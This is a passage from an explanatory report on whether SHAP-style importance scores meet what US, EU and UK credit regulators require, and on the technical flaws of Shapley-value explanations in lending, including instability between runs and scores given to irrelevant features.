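| Two-layer neural network | 68.4% | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Random forest | 67.9% | 69.7% | 0.757 |

Duke's lead over XGBoost is 0.6 percentage points, but accuracy varied by about two points between test samples, so the result is best treated as a tie. Dividing the columns' values into ranges mattered more than the choice of algorithm. It improved XGBoost by 2.3 points and logistic regression by 3.2, which brought the simpler logistic regression level with XGBoost.

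The same team built the winning model and ran its competitors, so the results call for some caution. The random forest did worse than a single decision tree, which scored 71.2% with thresholds. Forests usually beat single trees, so better tuning might have raised some of the other scores. But those scores would have to rise a good deal before a lender could say that choosing a readable model greatly reduced performance on these data.

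The model was also only partly readable, because the outside risk estimate summarizes other risk markers. A borrower could see how many points they lost for the estimate but not how it was calculated.

Duke's team still produced lists of factors. For a sample borrower with a 95.2% predicted risk, the team listed the four that contributed most: a recent delinquency, too few accounts with a clean record, and two entries for a short average credit history, one for each of two thresholds. This list closely resembles a set of reason codes. The team also offered similar past cases and rules. One rule covered 700 people with a low outside estimate and heavy use of revolving credit, all of whom the model rated high-risk. People still want a short list when a model is readable, but anyone who doubts the list can check it against the full calculation.

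### Did Duke break the rules?

In a 2019 article summarised in We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, Rudin and Joanna Radin wrote that FICO's challenge was to create a complicated black box and explain it, and that "one team did not follow the rules". The published terms do not fully support this account. FICO asked for models with "both high accuracy and explainability". Its call for entries, as Data Science Central reproduced it, invited explanations that might identify important variables or examples, or set out the logic of an algorithm. A readable model fits that description. In its own 2018 paper, the Duke team wrote more cautiously that the guidelines asked for things like variable importance and "did not necessarily ask for" a model that people could read as a whole.

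Like Duke, the winning team, from IBM, used an interpretable method. It learns short rules, and Chen and colleagues later measured its accuracy at 71.1%. Duke received a separate FICO Recognition Award. Yet when FICO announced the results, its vice president Jari Koister concluded that "complex machine learning algorithms can also be explainable". The judging had also favoured data scientists, since the main score depended on how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who knew the field and how long they took to read.

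FICO's researchers were closer to Rudin's view than that announcement suggests. In a post about their own experiments, FICO concluded that accurate predictions are possible without black boxes, at least in credit scoring. The researchers trained a complicated model, learned from it, and converted it into a scorecard with little loss. FICO has sold scorecards for decades, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the Duke figures also support it.

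If readable models were about as accurate, lenders must have had other reasons to use complicated ones, and one was to save labour. FICO found that the biggest benefit of machine learning in credit scoring was how efficiently it produced highly predictive models, though it also made them more opaque. Experts need time to build and check a scorecard. A bank that trains XGBoost and adds SHAP avoids much of that work and still has something to show when people ask for an explanation.

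Secrecy is another reason for choosing scores. Giving four factors per refusal reveals much less about a model than publishing its full table of points. The Duke team wondered whether FICO would want a model that customers could read, since the company might prefer to keep a "secret sauce". The team said it was not sure it had served FICO's needs as well as those of FICO's customers.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

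In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off, particularly for structured data with meaningful features. She points out that the graph DARPA used to illustrate the trade-off in its 2016 call was not based on data.

Her evidence includes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on any fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models, noticing errors in the records and false assumptions about them, and fixing the data. On this view, a readable model can be more accurate because people can see what is wrong with it.

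Rudin also argues that explanations of black boxes must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten. This is a strong objection to surrogates, such as a rule fitted to a neural network's outputs, but a weaker one to exact Shapley values, which are not meant to reproduce the model. They divide one output among the input features, and can do so correctly while leaving out almost everything else about the model. Rudin would call such results "summaries of predictions", which seems a fair name.

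Cynthia Rudin blames the popularity of black boxes partly on money. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool with more than 130 inputs that American courts use to predict reoffending. She reports that a three-line rule using age, sex and number of past offences is equally accurate, but no company could charge much for it. She adds that young researchers learn deep learning but not interpretable modelling, and that standard software offers little support for it. This fits the survey, in which ease of implementation was the most common reason for choosing a method.

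The replies are mostly about how widely the argument applies. A blog post, skeptric's *Interpretable models with Cynthia Rudin* (2020), called it hyperbolic to claim that readable models always work as well as black boxes, and preferred Rudin's more careful statement that most methods perform similarly "if tuned properly" on suitable data. Rudin has since made the bolder claim that readable models can match neural networks in computer vision too, but the credit results cannot support that, because they come from data with 23 named columns and photographs have no such columns.

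Hong and colleagues point out that a decision tree with thousands of branches or a rule list with hundreds of conditions is transparent in principle, but too large for anyone to take in. For large language models, there may be no readable alternative. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, accept in a 2026 position paper that explanations added after training are "often the only available tools" for such models.

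Rudin's argument is therefore strongest for loans and other tabular decisions, where SHAP is most established. The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues gives her slight support. Seven of the nine respondents who used only readable models said the approach had helped significantly, compared with 15 of the 34 who explained finished models. But nine people are too few to prove much, and those who choose readable models may be enthusiasts.

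### Scores as a debugging tool

A more favourable explanation for the popularity of scores is that they suit the people who use them. An engineer looking for a fault needs a quick clue, and can follow it up by changing the data, retraining the model and looking again. If the clue is misleading, the engineer loses only an afternoon. Scores are good at revealing when a model depends heavily on an input it should ignore, such as the snow behind LIME's wolves or the header words in its newsgroup messages.

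In the interviews, Organization B had trained a model to detect raised cheeks, and heatmaps showed that it relied on the mouth, because people who smile also raise their cheeks. A consultant told Hong and colleagues that the most important features were usually banal, but that the fifth or sixth was often something new that a business could influence. Ranked features also gave data scientists something to discuss with colleagues who knew the business but not the mathematics. In the survey, 18 of the 34 respondents aimed to debug or improve a model, and 26 said that their method had helped at least moderately.

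Scores help engineers debug models, which makes their choice look sensible. Rudin would answer that readable models are even easier to debug. In an interview with AIhub, she said that experts can properly criticise a model only when they understand it. She is probably right for someone starting a new credit model, but an engineer who inherits a working model and has a deadline will usually find it quicker to run SHAP than to rebuild it.

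Engineers can also misuse the scores. Five of the 34 respondents assumed, without checking, that their explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Organization A's analysts likewise looked for the features that a person would use. This kind of check can catch a model that relies on something absurd, but it is much less likely to catch a wrong explanation that looks plausible.

People outside the engineering team wanted explanations they could act on. The head of AI at a bank told Hong and colleagues that the bank's representatives wanted to know, for example, how to turn a declined loan into an accepted one. A data scientist in healthcare said that a list of the top ten features was not very useful to doctors if they could do nothing about those features. She needed several discussions with the doctors to work out what to show them instead.

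## Did regulators ask for importance scores?

Regulators mostly did not ask for importance scores. American agencies told lenders to give refused applicants specific and accurate reasons, and told banks to understand and document their models, but they left the method open. In Europe, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and the example the EU's highest court gave in 2025 looks more like a counterfactual than a table of scores. Attribution became a way to comply because it ranks factors, which suits the lists of reasons lenders send to refused applicants, and because someone had to turn the open wording into a procedure banks could run.

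### The consumer bureau's doubts in 2020

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) was friendly to the new models at first. Its 2020 blog post *Innovation spotlight* began with the 26 million Americans who had no credit record and the 19 million whose records were too thin for a widely used scoring model. Lenders might be able to assess some of these people with models that used more kinds of information. But the CFPB thought uncertainty about the rules, particularly those on adverse action notices, might be holding lenders back. If a model's output depends on "complex interrelationships" between factors, it is not obvious which factors to give as the reasons for a refusal.

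The CFPB pointed to flexibility that lenders already had. They did not have to tell applicants how or why a factor had counted against them, which would help if the model relied on an unintuitive relationship, and they did not have to use any particular list of reasons. The CFPB offered legal protection to companies that wanted to try new kinds of notice, and suggested interactive features and more information about how the lender makes decisions.

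It was also unsure how the two methods that the Federal Reserve Board approved in 1982 applied to AI models. It wanted to know how accurate "explainability methods" were, particularly for deep learning and complex ensembles, and how a lender could describe unusual data or interactions in a reason that consumers would understand.

The CFPB did not name SHAP or any other method. Under the heading "Use of AI/ML and Explainability", it discussed only how to produce reasons for a notice, as one would expect from a consumer regulator writing about one legal duty. In this official post, then, the CFPB was already treating an "explainability method" as a tool for finding the few factors behind a single refusal.

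### Complexity is no excuse

Two years later the CFPB was much stricter. Its policy statement *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), known as Circular 2022-03, says that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. A lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence, and if it cannot give accurate reasons for a model's decisions, it may not use the model to make them. The CFPB also added a banner to the 2020 post calling it an incomplete description of the law.

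The circular discusses explanation methods only in its first endnote. There the CFPB noted that some lenders rely on post-hoc explanations, warned that these "approximate models", and said that lenders must be able to validate the approximations, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models". The last phrase gives some support to Rudin's view that lenders should use interpretable models.

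The warning about approximation applies more to LIME than to exact Shapley values, as does Rudin's objection to surrogates. A lender using Shapley values would still have to show that the factors with the largest shares were the principal reasons for the refusal. The CFPB did not describe a test for this or say how close an approximation had to be. Depending on how cautious they were, lenders could have read the endnote as a reason to build a scorecard or as permission to run SHAP and file a validation report.

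The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), or Circular 2023-03, was about how lenders word their reasons for refusing credit. The CFPB reminded them that they may not just tick whichever reason on the government's sample form comes closest to the true one. If a model refuses someone because of their profession, giving the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law, even if the lender believes that the profession matters because it predicts income.

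The same goes for lenders that cut a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shops. "Purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason, and the lender might have to name the type of shop, its location or the goods. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission had already accused CompuCredit of reducing credit limits partly because customers used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

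The CFPB explained that it was strict about this because lenders do not have to say how a factor relates to repayment, so consumers depend more on knowing exactly which factor the lender used, especially when the connection is not intuitive.

Importance scores can help a lender find the factor, but they do not settle how broadly to describe it. Imagine a model with these four attributions for one customer:

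| Feature | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Late payments | −0.09 |
| Type of shop | −0.05 |
| Location of shop | −0.04 |
| Type of goods | −0.03 |

Late payments come first if the lender ranks the columns separately. If it treats the last three as one factor, shopping comes first with −0.12. The second ranking is arguably fairer to the customer, who would otherwise see the largest influence on the decision split into smaller factors. But the natural name for the combined factor is "purchasing history", which the CFPB thought too vague. The lender would have to rank the group and then describe its members. Neither circular explained how to do this, and SHAP will produce attributions for whatever columns the lender supplies.

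### What remains of the circulars in 2026

Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* gives 12 May 2025 as the withdrawal date for both, and the bureau has replaced the text of the 2023 circular on its website with the words "Content has been archived". The bureau withdrew them as part of a group of 67 documents. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the CFPB did not question the content or conclusions of any of them. It had adopted a general policy against issuing guidance and planned to review whether to reinstate some documents. According to Mondaq's *CFPB Rescinds 67 Guidance Documents*, Russell Vought, the bureau's acting director, said that the bureau will reissue guidance only if it is necessary and "reduces compliance burdens".

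The withdrawal did not change lenders' duties, which come from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B. The circulars were policy statements, and the CFPB had stated in the second one that circulars impose no legal requirements on outside parties. The CFPB's official commentary still requires accurate reasons and has no exception for complicated models. A lender that sent inaccurate reasons in late 2026 and blamed its neural network would therefore have no better defence than in 2022. State attorneys general can also enforce these laws.

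Lenders no longer have the explicit warning about post-hoc methods or the examples about professions and shopping. The withdrawal also suggests that federal enforcement is a lower priority, though the rule itself has not changed.

*CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, covers a later CFPB rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. The rule removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be breaking the law if its practices harmed a protected group, whatever its motives. None of the three main changes in the summary concerns adverse action notices. But the Senate committee that backed the right to reasons in 1976 had expected courts to look at effects as well as motives. If courts follow the new rule, deterring discrimination will depend more on the notices, which are badly suited to finding unintentional discrimination because a list of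 four factors cannot reveal a pattern across thousands of applicants.

### What bank supervisors meant by "explainable"

Banks also answer to supervisors, who want to know whether a bad model could lose the bank money. For fifteen years the main American text on this was *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

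The Federal Reserve wanted "effective challenge", in which informed people with no stake in a model look for its weaknesses and have enough influence to get it changed. Banks were to check a model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design and choice of variables made sense given evidence and published research. They were also to monitor the model in use and compare its predictions with what later happened. The documentation had to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it operates, its limitations and its key assumptions.

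The Federal Reserve's 2011 letter names no explanation method, and LIME and SHAP did not exist yet. Its requirements mostly concern the model as a whole. From a file of attributions for individual borrowers, a newcomer could learn which features affected each score, but not how the model combines them, where its data came from or when it is likely to fail. Attributions averaged across borrowers come a little closer to meeting the requirements, because a reviewer can use them to see whether the model relies on inappropriate variables.

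In *Model Risk Management*, a 2021 handbook for bank examiners, the OCC wrote that model developers' choices of theory, sample, inputs and numerical routines should be "transparent and explainable in documentation". Here "explainable" refers to the developers' reasoning, which SHAP cannot supply because it starts from the finished model.

The OCC also used "explainability" to refer to outcomes. Kevin Greenfield, a senior OCC official, listed it among four key risks of AI when he testified to Congress in May 2022. Mondaq's *Supervisory Expectations for Artificial Intelligence Outlined by US OCC* gives the definition as the extent to which a bank's staff understand and can explain the outcomes of its AI. A chart of feature importance looks like a direct way to explain an outcome, but it is weaker evidence of understanding, since staff can present a chart without understanding the model behind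 it.

SR 11-7 is no longer in force either. The banking agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it was also rescinding its handbook and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

The new guidance comes closer than any earlier American text to suggesting something like importance scores. In the passage on conceptual soundness, the agencies accept that examining a model's theory may matter for some models, but say that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. They do not specify the measures there, so a bank whose model consists of a thousand boosted trees, with no theory to examine, could reasonably take this to include SHAP. Measuring the finished model may now replace part of the 2011 check, which was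 on whether the design made sense.

The guidance still sets no enforceable standards. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies wrote that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover generative AI or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including those two kinds.

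### NIST's principles are much wider than scores

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement institute, is not a regulator, but companies and agencies often borrow its definitions. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out what NIST thought an explainable system should do:

- Explanation: it supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
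- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough.

The table of scores for the refused loan meets the first principle, but almost anything would. Phillips and colleagues deliberately chose a broad definition and wrote that the first principle sets no standard of quality. A wrong or baffling explanation would satisfy it. A company that asks only "Does the product provide explanations?" has checked this principle but not the others.

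Whether the table is meaningful depends on the reader. Phillips and colleagues expect a developer and a customer to want different things, and they accept that a short explanation may have to leave out details that matter to an expert. The accuracy of an explanation is separate from whether the decision was right, because a system can correctly refuse an applicant and still misreport why. NIST found in 2021 that researchers were still working on ways to measure explanation accuracy.

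The table does not satisfy the fourth principle. If an applicant has just arrived from abroad and the model has never processed a similar record, SHAP will still produce a full set of scores that add up correctly. The loan officer cannot tell from those scores that the prediction is a guess. NIST's example of better behaviour is a bird classifier that receives a blurred photograph and reports that it has found a bird but cannot identify the species.

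NIST also considered how people receive explanations. It classed most methods as "declarative", meaning that the system gives a fixed answer to a fixed question. Others let the user choose the question. The richest kind would be a conversation in which the system could also ask the user questions, but Phillips and colleagues wrote that they knew of no system that could yet do this. MYCIN, which answered WHY and HOW questions in the 1970s, would have been in the middle category. A SHAP chart is declarative, so on this scale it is less interactive than MYCIN was.

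NIST added that a system may count as more explainable if it can produce more than one type of explanation, so it gave no support to the idea that one kind of output is enough. But LIME is the first local method described in its survey of existing algorithms, and an engineer looking for something to install would probably have gone straight to that part.

### Europe's "meaningful information"

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people rights over their data and restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect them. Under Article 22, companies may make such decisions only in certain cases, and the person can usually demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to tell people about these decisions when they collect or obtain the data,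 including "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 uses the same phrase and lets people ask for this information later.

The words "an explanation of the decision" appear only in Recital 71, part of the GDPR's introductory text, which helps courts interpret the law but is not binding by itself. This led to a long argument. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would create a "right to explanation". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that it would not. They pointed out that legislators had left the explanation out of the binding articles, and that a notice under Article 13 comes before any decision exists, so it can describe only how the system works in general. They read the same wording in Article 15 in the same limited way.

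Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed, arguing that information is meaningful only if it is meaningful to the person who receives it and helps them use their rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that general and specific explanations are so easy to separate. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, anyone who understands its logic and has the applicant's data can work out why it refused that applicant. Their reading fits Article 22 better, since it is hard to contest a decision without knowing what it was based on.

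The argument was over whether people had a right to an explanation of their own case. Such a right would not by itself have required the explanation to be a list of scores. Later that year, Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed counterfactual explanations with Chris Russell, partly to help people without waiting for the legal question to be settled.

The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the question on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her finances inadequate. She asked Dun & Bradstreet for information about the logic involved, and the dispute over what it had to tell her went through the Austrian authorities and courts. The Court had already held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can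 itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

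The judges also suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result, which is close to the definition of a counterfactual explanation. In the loan example, the bank could write, "With one late payment, your score would have been 0.71, and we would have accepted you."

Importance scores arguably satisfy part of the judgment. The Court wanted people to understand which of their data the company used and how, and a table of attributions shows which data and something of how. The passage about variation is only an example, and a company could probably satisfy it with a chart showing how the person's score changes as income rises. But a company that sent only SHAP values would struggle to argue that it had explained the procedure, because those values omit the decision threshold and depend on a baseline that played no part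 in the decision. If the judgment has to be read as favoring one of the two formats, the counterfactual is the safer reading.

### The AI Act arrives late

The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires the developer to make such a system transparent enough for the organisation using it, such as a bank, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer must also supply instructions covering, among other things, accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, any capabilities of the system that help explain its output.

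Article 86 gives a person who suffers a seriously harmful decision based on such a system the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation must come from the organisation that used the system, not the company that built it. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so for fully automated refusals, people may rely mostly on the GDPR. Article 86 adds more when a loan officer makes the final decision after seeing the system's score.

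"Main elements" resembles the American "principal reasons", and a lender could easily provide them as a short ranked list. But to understand the system's role, an applicant might need facts that no attribution method will reveal, such as that the score was advisory and that the loan officer overrules it in one case in twenty.

None of this had been tested on lenders by late 2026. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date applies to credit scoring, and the postponed duties include Article 13. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on the same list of high-risk systems, so it is probably of little use to borrowers before December 2027.

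### Six kinds of explanation in Britain

British regulators gave the clearest official account of how much the word could cover. In 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in the UK, and the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre, published *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*. It describes six types of explanation, which would look like this for the refused loan:

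| Type | What the applicant would learn |
|---|---|
| Rationale | Why the bank refused |
| Responsibility | Who built and runs the system, and who can review the decision |
| Data | Which data the bank used, and where they came from |
| Fairness | What the bank did to prevent bias |
| Safety and performance | How accurate and reliable the system is |
| Impact | How the bank considered the effects on applicants and society |

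Feature attribution belongs to the first row, where rules and counterfactuals are alternatives to it. The other five rows depend on written documentation. The guidance also separates explanations of a particular outcome from explanations of the process, meaning how an organisation designed and governed the system. Phillips and colleagues adopted this distinction at NIST.

The guidance is not binding, and it includes LIME and SHAP among the technical options for explaining a decision's rationale. The other five types of explanation did not appear in the Bank of England's 2024 results on explainability, though the Bank was asking about techniques.

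### From open wording to a SHAP chart

If the rules did not ask for importance scores, someone had to interpret them that way, and some of the steps are documented. Software companies sold lenders help with the uncertainty. In *Here’s how ML underwriting fits within Federal Model Risk Management guidelines*, Zest AI, which sells credit models, tells lenders that the 2011 guidance does not explicitly address machine learning and that many of them are waiting for clarity. It quotes a regulator's statement that bank managers should be able to "explain and defend" their modelling decisions, agrees enthusiastically, and offers to bridge the gap. Zest AI has a commercial incentive to make that gap look both worrying and easy to close.

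Banks' own researchers helped connect the law to feature attribution. Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo published one of the most direct arguments, starting from the duty to explain a refusal and ending with Shapley values. The argument is short because Shapley values generalise the 1982 methods, so the notice can keep the same format. Some companies reduced explainability further, to the "checkbox" that Bhatt and colleagues described.

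Direct evidence that regulators asked for importance scores is missing. The best evidence would be a bank's validation template with a line for a SHAP chart, or an examiner's letter accepting one, but banks rarely publish such documents. Without them, we can reasonably infer that many compliance teams accept attribution charts, but not that supervisors require them. Companies may also have influenced regulators. By 2020 the CFPB was writing about the industry's "explainability methods" and asking whether they were accurate, which suggests that it took the term from companies already using the tools.

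Fernando Pérez-Cruz, Jermy Prenio and colleagues reviewed the rules in *Managing Explanations* (2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. They found that most existing guidelines on model risk do not mention explainability explicitly. It is implicit in requirements for documentation, validation and review, which may be hard for complex AI models to meet. They warn that popular explanation techniques, including SHAP and LIME, can be inaccurate and unstable. They suggest that authorities may have to accept less explainable models that perform better, if other safeguards are in place.

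That recommendation depends on a trade-off between performance and explainability, which the FICO challenge makes doubtful for ordinary credit data. A supervisor could reasonably ask a bank to show that its complicated model performs better than a simpler one before accepting a weaker explanation of it.

### What the reasons were supposed to be for

Legal scholars have questioned an assumption more basic than the choice of method, that people can judge a rule once they know it. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas separate two problems that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if nobody can work out the rules it follows, and non-intuitive if people can see the rules but not why they make sense. Most laws and technical methods address inscrutability because they assume that knowing the rule is enough to judge it.

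This assumption works for "three late payments", because most people have a rough idea why late payments matter, but not for the Federal Reserve Board's old example, "age of automobile". Knowing that factor doesn't help the applicant tell whether the decision was sensible, arbitrary or a disguised way of sorting people by wealth or race. Even a perfect attribution method wouldn't help. Machine learning makes this problem more common, since lenders use it partly to find patterns that people would not have thought of.

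Selbst and Barocas conclude that regulators should ask why a model is the way it is as well as how it works. To answer the first question, they want companies to document what the developers chose to predict, which data they used, what alternatives they rejected and how they tested the result, so that others can question these decisions. Companies can write self-serving documents, and an outsider may find them harder to check than a formula. But bank supervisors had required similar records since 2011, so the proposal is fairly realistic for lenders.

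In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan group the two kinds of explanation together because both pick out a few features and omit the rest. Principal reasons are the factors that counted against an applicant, and fixing them may not be enough to change the decision. Counterfactual explanations offer something like a guarantee that the changes they describe would be enough, but they have several of the same difficulties.

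Telling a rejected loan applicant which features to change may not help them. The action they take to change one feature can also change another. An applicant told that their income is too low may change jobs to earn more, and then lose points for having been in the job for only a month. Software also needs a common scale to decide whether £5,000 of extra income is a smaller change than two more years at the same address. It can base that scale on the spread of values in the training data, but that spread doesn't show which change is easier for this applicant. A change that improves the score may also do harm elsewhere in the applicant's life, and the lender may have retrained the model by the time they apply again.

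Someone therefore has to choose which features to mention, and under current practice the lender does. It could choose the ones that help the applicant most, the ones that are least embarrassing, or the ones that encourage people to buy another of its products. The applicant sees only the features it chose. To choose well, the lender would need to know what each applicant can realistically change, which may depend on whether they are caring for a parent or planning to move. Barocas and colleagues point out that to give people more useful explanations, the lender would have to collect more information about their private lives.

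## Do the scores correctly answer the questions they are used for?

An exact SHAP calculation correctly divides the difference between a model's output and a baseline among the input features, but people usually want to know something else. A lender can use the scores as reasons for refusing an applicant if it chooses the comparison carefully and checks that the list of reasons is stable. The scores are a poor guide to what an applicant should change, and rerunning the model with different inputs works better. Engineers can use them to discover that a model relies on a bad feature, but not to prove that it doesn't. There is little evidence that the scores improve people's decisions, although SHAP helped in one version of the task in one large experiment.

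### A factor that made no difference

An adverse action notice should name the factors that counted against this applicant. SHAP can give a score to a factor that made no difference to them. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, show this with a model of three yes-or-no features:

output = (x₁ AND x₂) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₃)

Suppose the model belongs to a lender with different rules for existing and new customers. Let x₁ mean that the applicant is an existing customer, x₂ that they have a clean payment record, and x₃ that they have a guarantor. The model approves existing customers with a clean record and new customers with a guarantor. It refuses an existing customer who has missed payments and has a guarantor.

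The guarantor is irrelevant here, because the lender's rule for existing customers does not mention guarantors. Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output. The only such set for this refusal is being an existing customer and lacking a clean record.

To calculate the SHAP scores, suppose that all eight combinations of the three features are equally common. The average outputs are then:

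| What is known about the applicant | Average output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 |
| Existing customer | 1/2 |
| No clean record | 1/4 |
| Guarantor | 3/4 |
| Existing customer, no clean record | 0 |
| Existing customer, guarantor | 1/2 |
| No clean record, guarantor | 1/2 |
| All three | 0 |

Learning about the guarantor raises the average by 1/4 if we learn it first or after only the payment record. It changes nothing once we know that the applicant is an existing customer. Shapley's weights for the first two cases are 1/3 and 1/6, so the guarantor scores 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8. Being an existing customer scores −1/4 and the payment record −3/8, so the three scores add up to −1/2, as they should. The guarantor gets a positive score because SHAP averages over cases in which the lender does not know whether the applicant is a customer, even though the lender does know.

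This mistake would not make the letter wrong, because the guarantor's score is positive and a list of negative factors would still name the right two. But Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example where such a list would be wrong. One feature is enough by itself to guarantee the output, but its SHAP score is 0. The only negative score, −0.5, belongs to an irrelevant feature, so the list would contain only that feature. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any even number of features from four upwards, there is a model in which an irrelevant feature has a non-zero score and a relevant one scores zero.

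The guarantor's score is correct by SHAP's own definition, since guarantors do raise this model's output on average. But the CFPB's commentary requires reasons that describe the factors "actually considered", and Huang and Marques-Silva's definition seems closer to that.

A better baseline also corrects the scores in the guarantor example. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with an accepted customer who has a clean record and no guarantor. Both people are existing customers, so the guarantor never affects the output when SHAP switches between their values. The payment record gets the whole difference of −1, and the other two features get 0. This resembles the first method that the Federal Reserve Board approved in 1982, which compares refused applicants with people who narrowly passed.

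### The repair proposed in 2026

Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula, but a coalition of features no longer earns the model's average output. Instead,

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S at the applicant's values guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise.

For the refused customer, only coalitions that contain both customer status and the payment record have a value of 1, so those two features score 1/2 each and the guarantor scores 0. When the scores are calculated exactly, a feature scores 0 if and only if it is irrelevant.

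The repaired scores no longer show how far each feature moved the applicant's probability, so they answer a different question from the original attributions. Guarantees are also hard to check for complicated models. In those cases nuSHAP, the software that Létoffé and colleagues describe, checks only a sample of records and treats a set of features as sufficient if nothing in the sample contradicts it. If few records in the sample resemble the applicant, a set may pass because there is too little evidence to contradict it.

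They compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a measure that runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match and gives most weight to the top of the list. The average was 0.84 on a small iris flower dataset, 0.37 on census records and 0.0 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the tools. That claim is too strong for the iris data but fair for most of the other datasets.

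Some of that difference may come from approximation. Huang and Marques-Silva had earlier compared the SHAP software with exact Shapley values for 3,200 cases from six small datasets. The software put all the features in the correct order in only 113 cases, or 3.5%.

None of these examples shows how often a model trained on real loans misleads a lender. FinRegLab, an American research organisation, studied that setting with Stanford researchers in a 2022 report. They ran tools from seven technology companies, along with open-source ones, on models of consumer credit risk. One of their tests was whether changing the features a tool identified moved the model's prediction. Some tools reliably found features that mattered, but others did less well, and no tool was best for every purpose. This is the most encouraging evidence for lenders, who could run the same kind of test on their own models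 before sending any letters.

### Two letters for one refusal

A lender that runs SHAP twice on the same model, application and prediction can get two different lists of leading factors, only because SHAP's random sampling differs between runs. Hwang and colleagues give the example of an applicant they call Alice. In one run, her leading factors are the amount of credit, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another, they are her savings, her checking account and her credit history.

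To find out how common this is, they trained five types of model on four datasets. They then held each model fixed and explained every test case five times, with a fresh sample of 100 background records each time. These are the results for one type of neural network:

| Dataset | People | Leading feature changed at least once in five runs | Leading feature differed between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
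| German Credit | 198 | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 11.4% | 5.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 67.7% | 42.9% |

On the largest credit dataset, about two-thirds of people would not have had the same leading reason in every run. The scores barely changed, and the runs looked almost identical by the usual measure of distance between two lists of numbers. Several features probably had similar scores, so a tiny change was enough to reorder them. Lenders send applicants the order and not the numbers, so a measure that ignores order will miss the problem. On the same dataset, explanations of confident predictions were sometimes less stable than explanations of borderline ones, so the model's confidence did not guarantee a stable explanation either.

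A larger background sample makes the top-ranked features more consistent between runs. With 100 background records, two runs on the Give Me Some Credit dataset had different top-three features 49% of the time. With 1,600 records, this fell to 19%. But the calculation is slow. Even with 100 records, explaining the predictions for 9,000 people once took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

Hwang and colleagues also tested a popular shortcut, which replaces the background data with a small set of typical records. It made the runs agree with one another, but often on a different answer from the one the lender meant to calculate. For a decision tree, the top three features differed from those calculated with all the training data in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for ordinary random samples.

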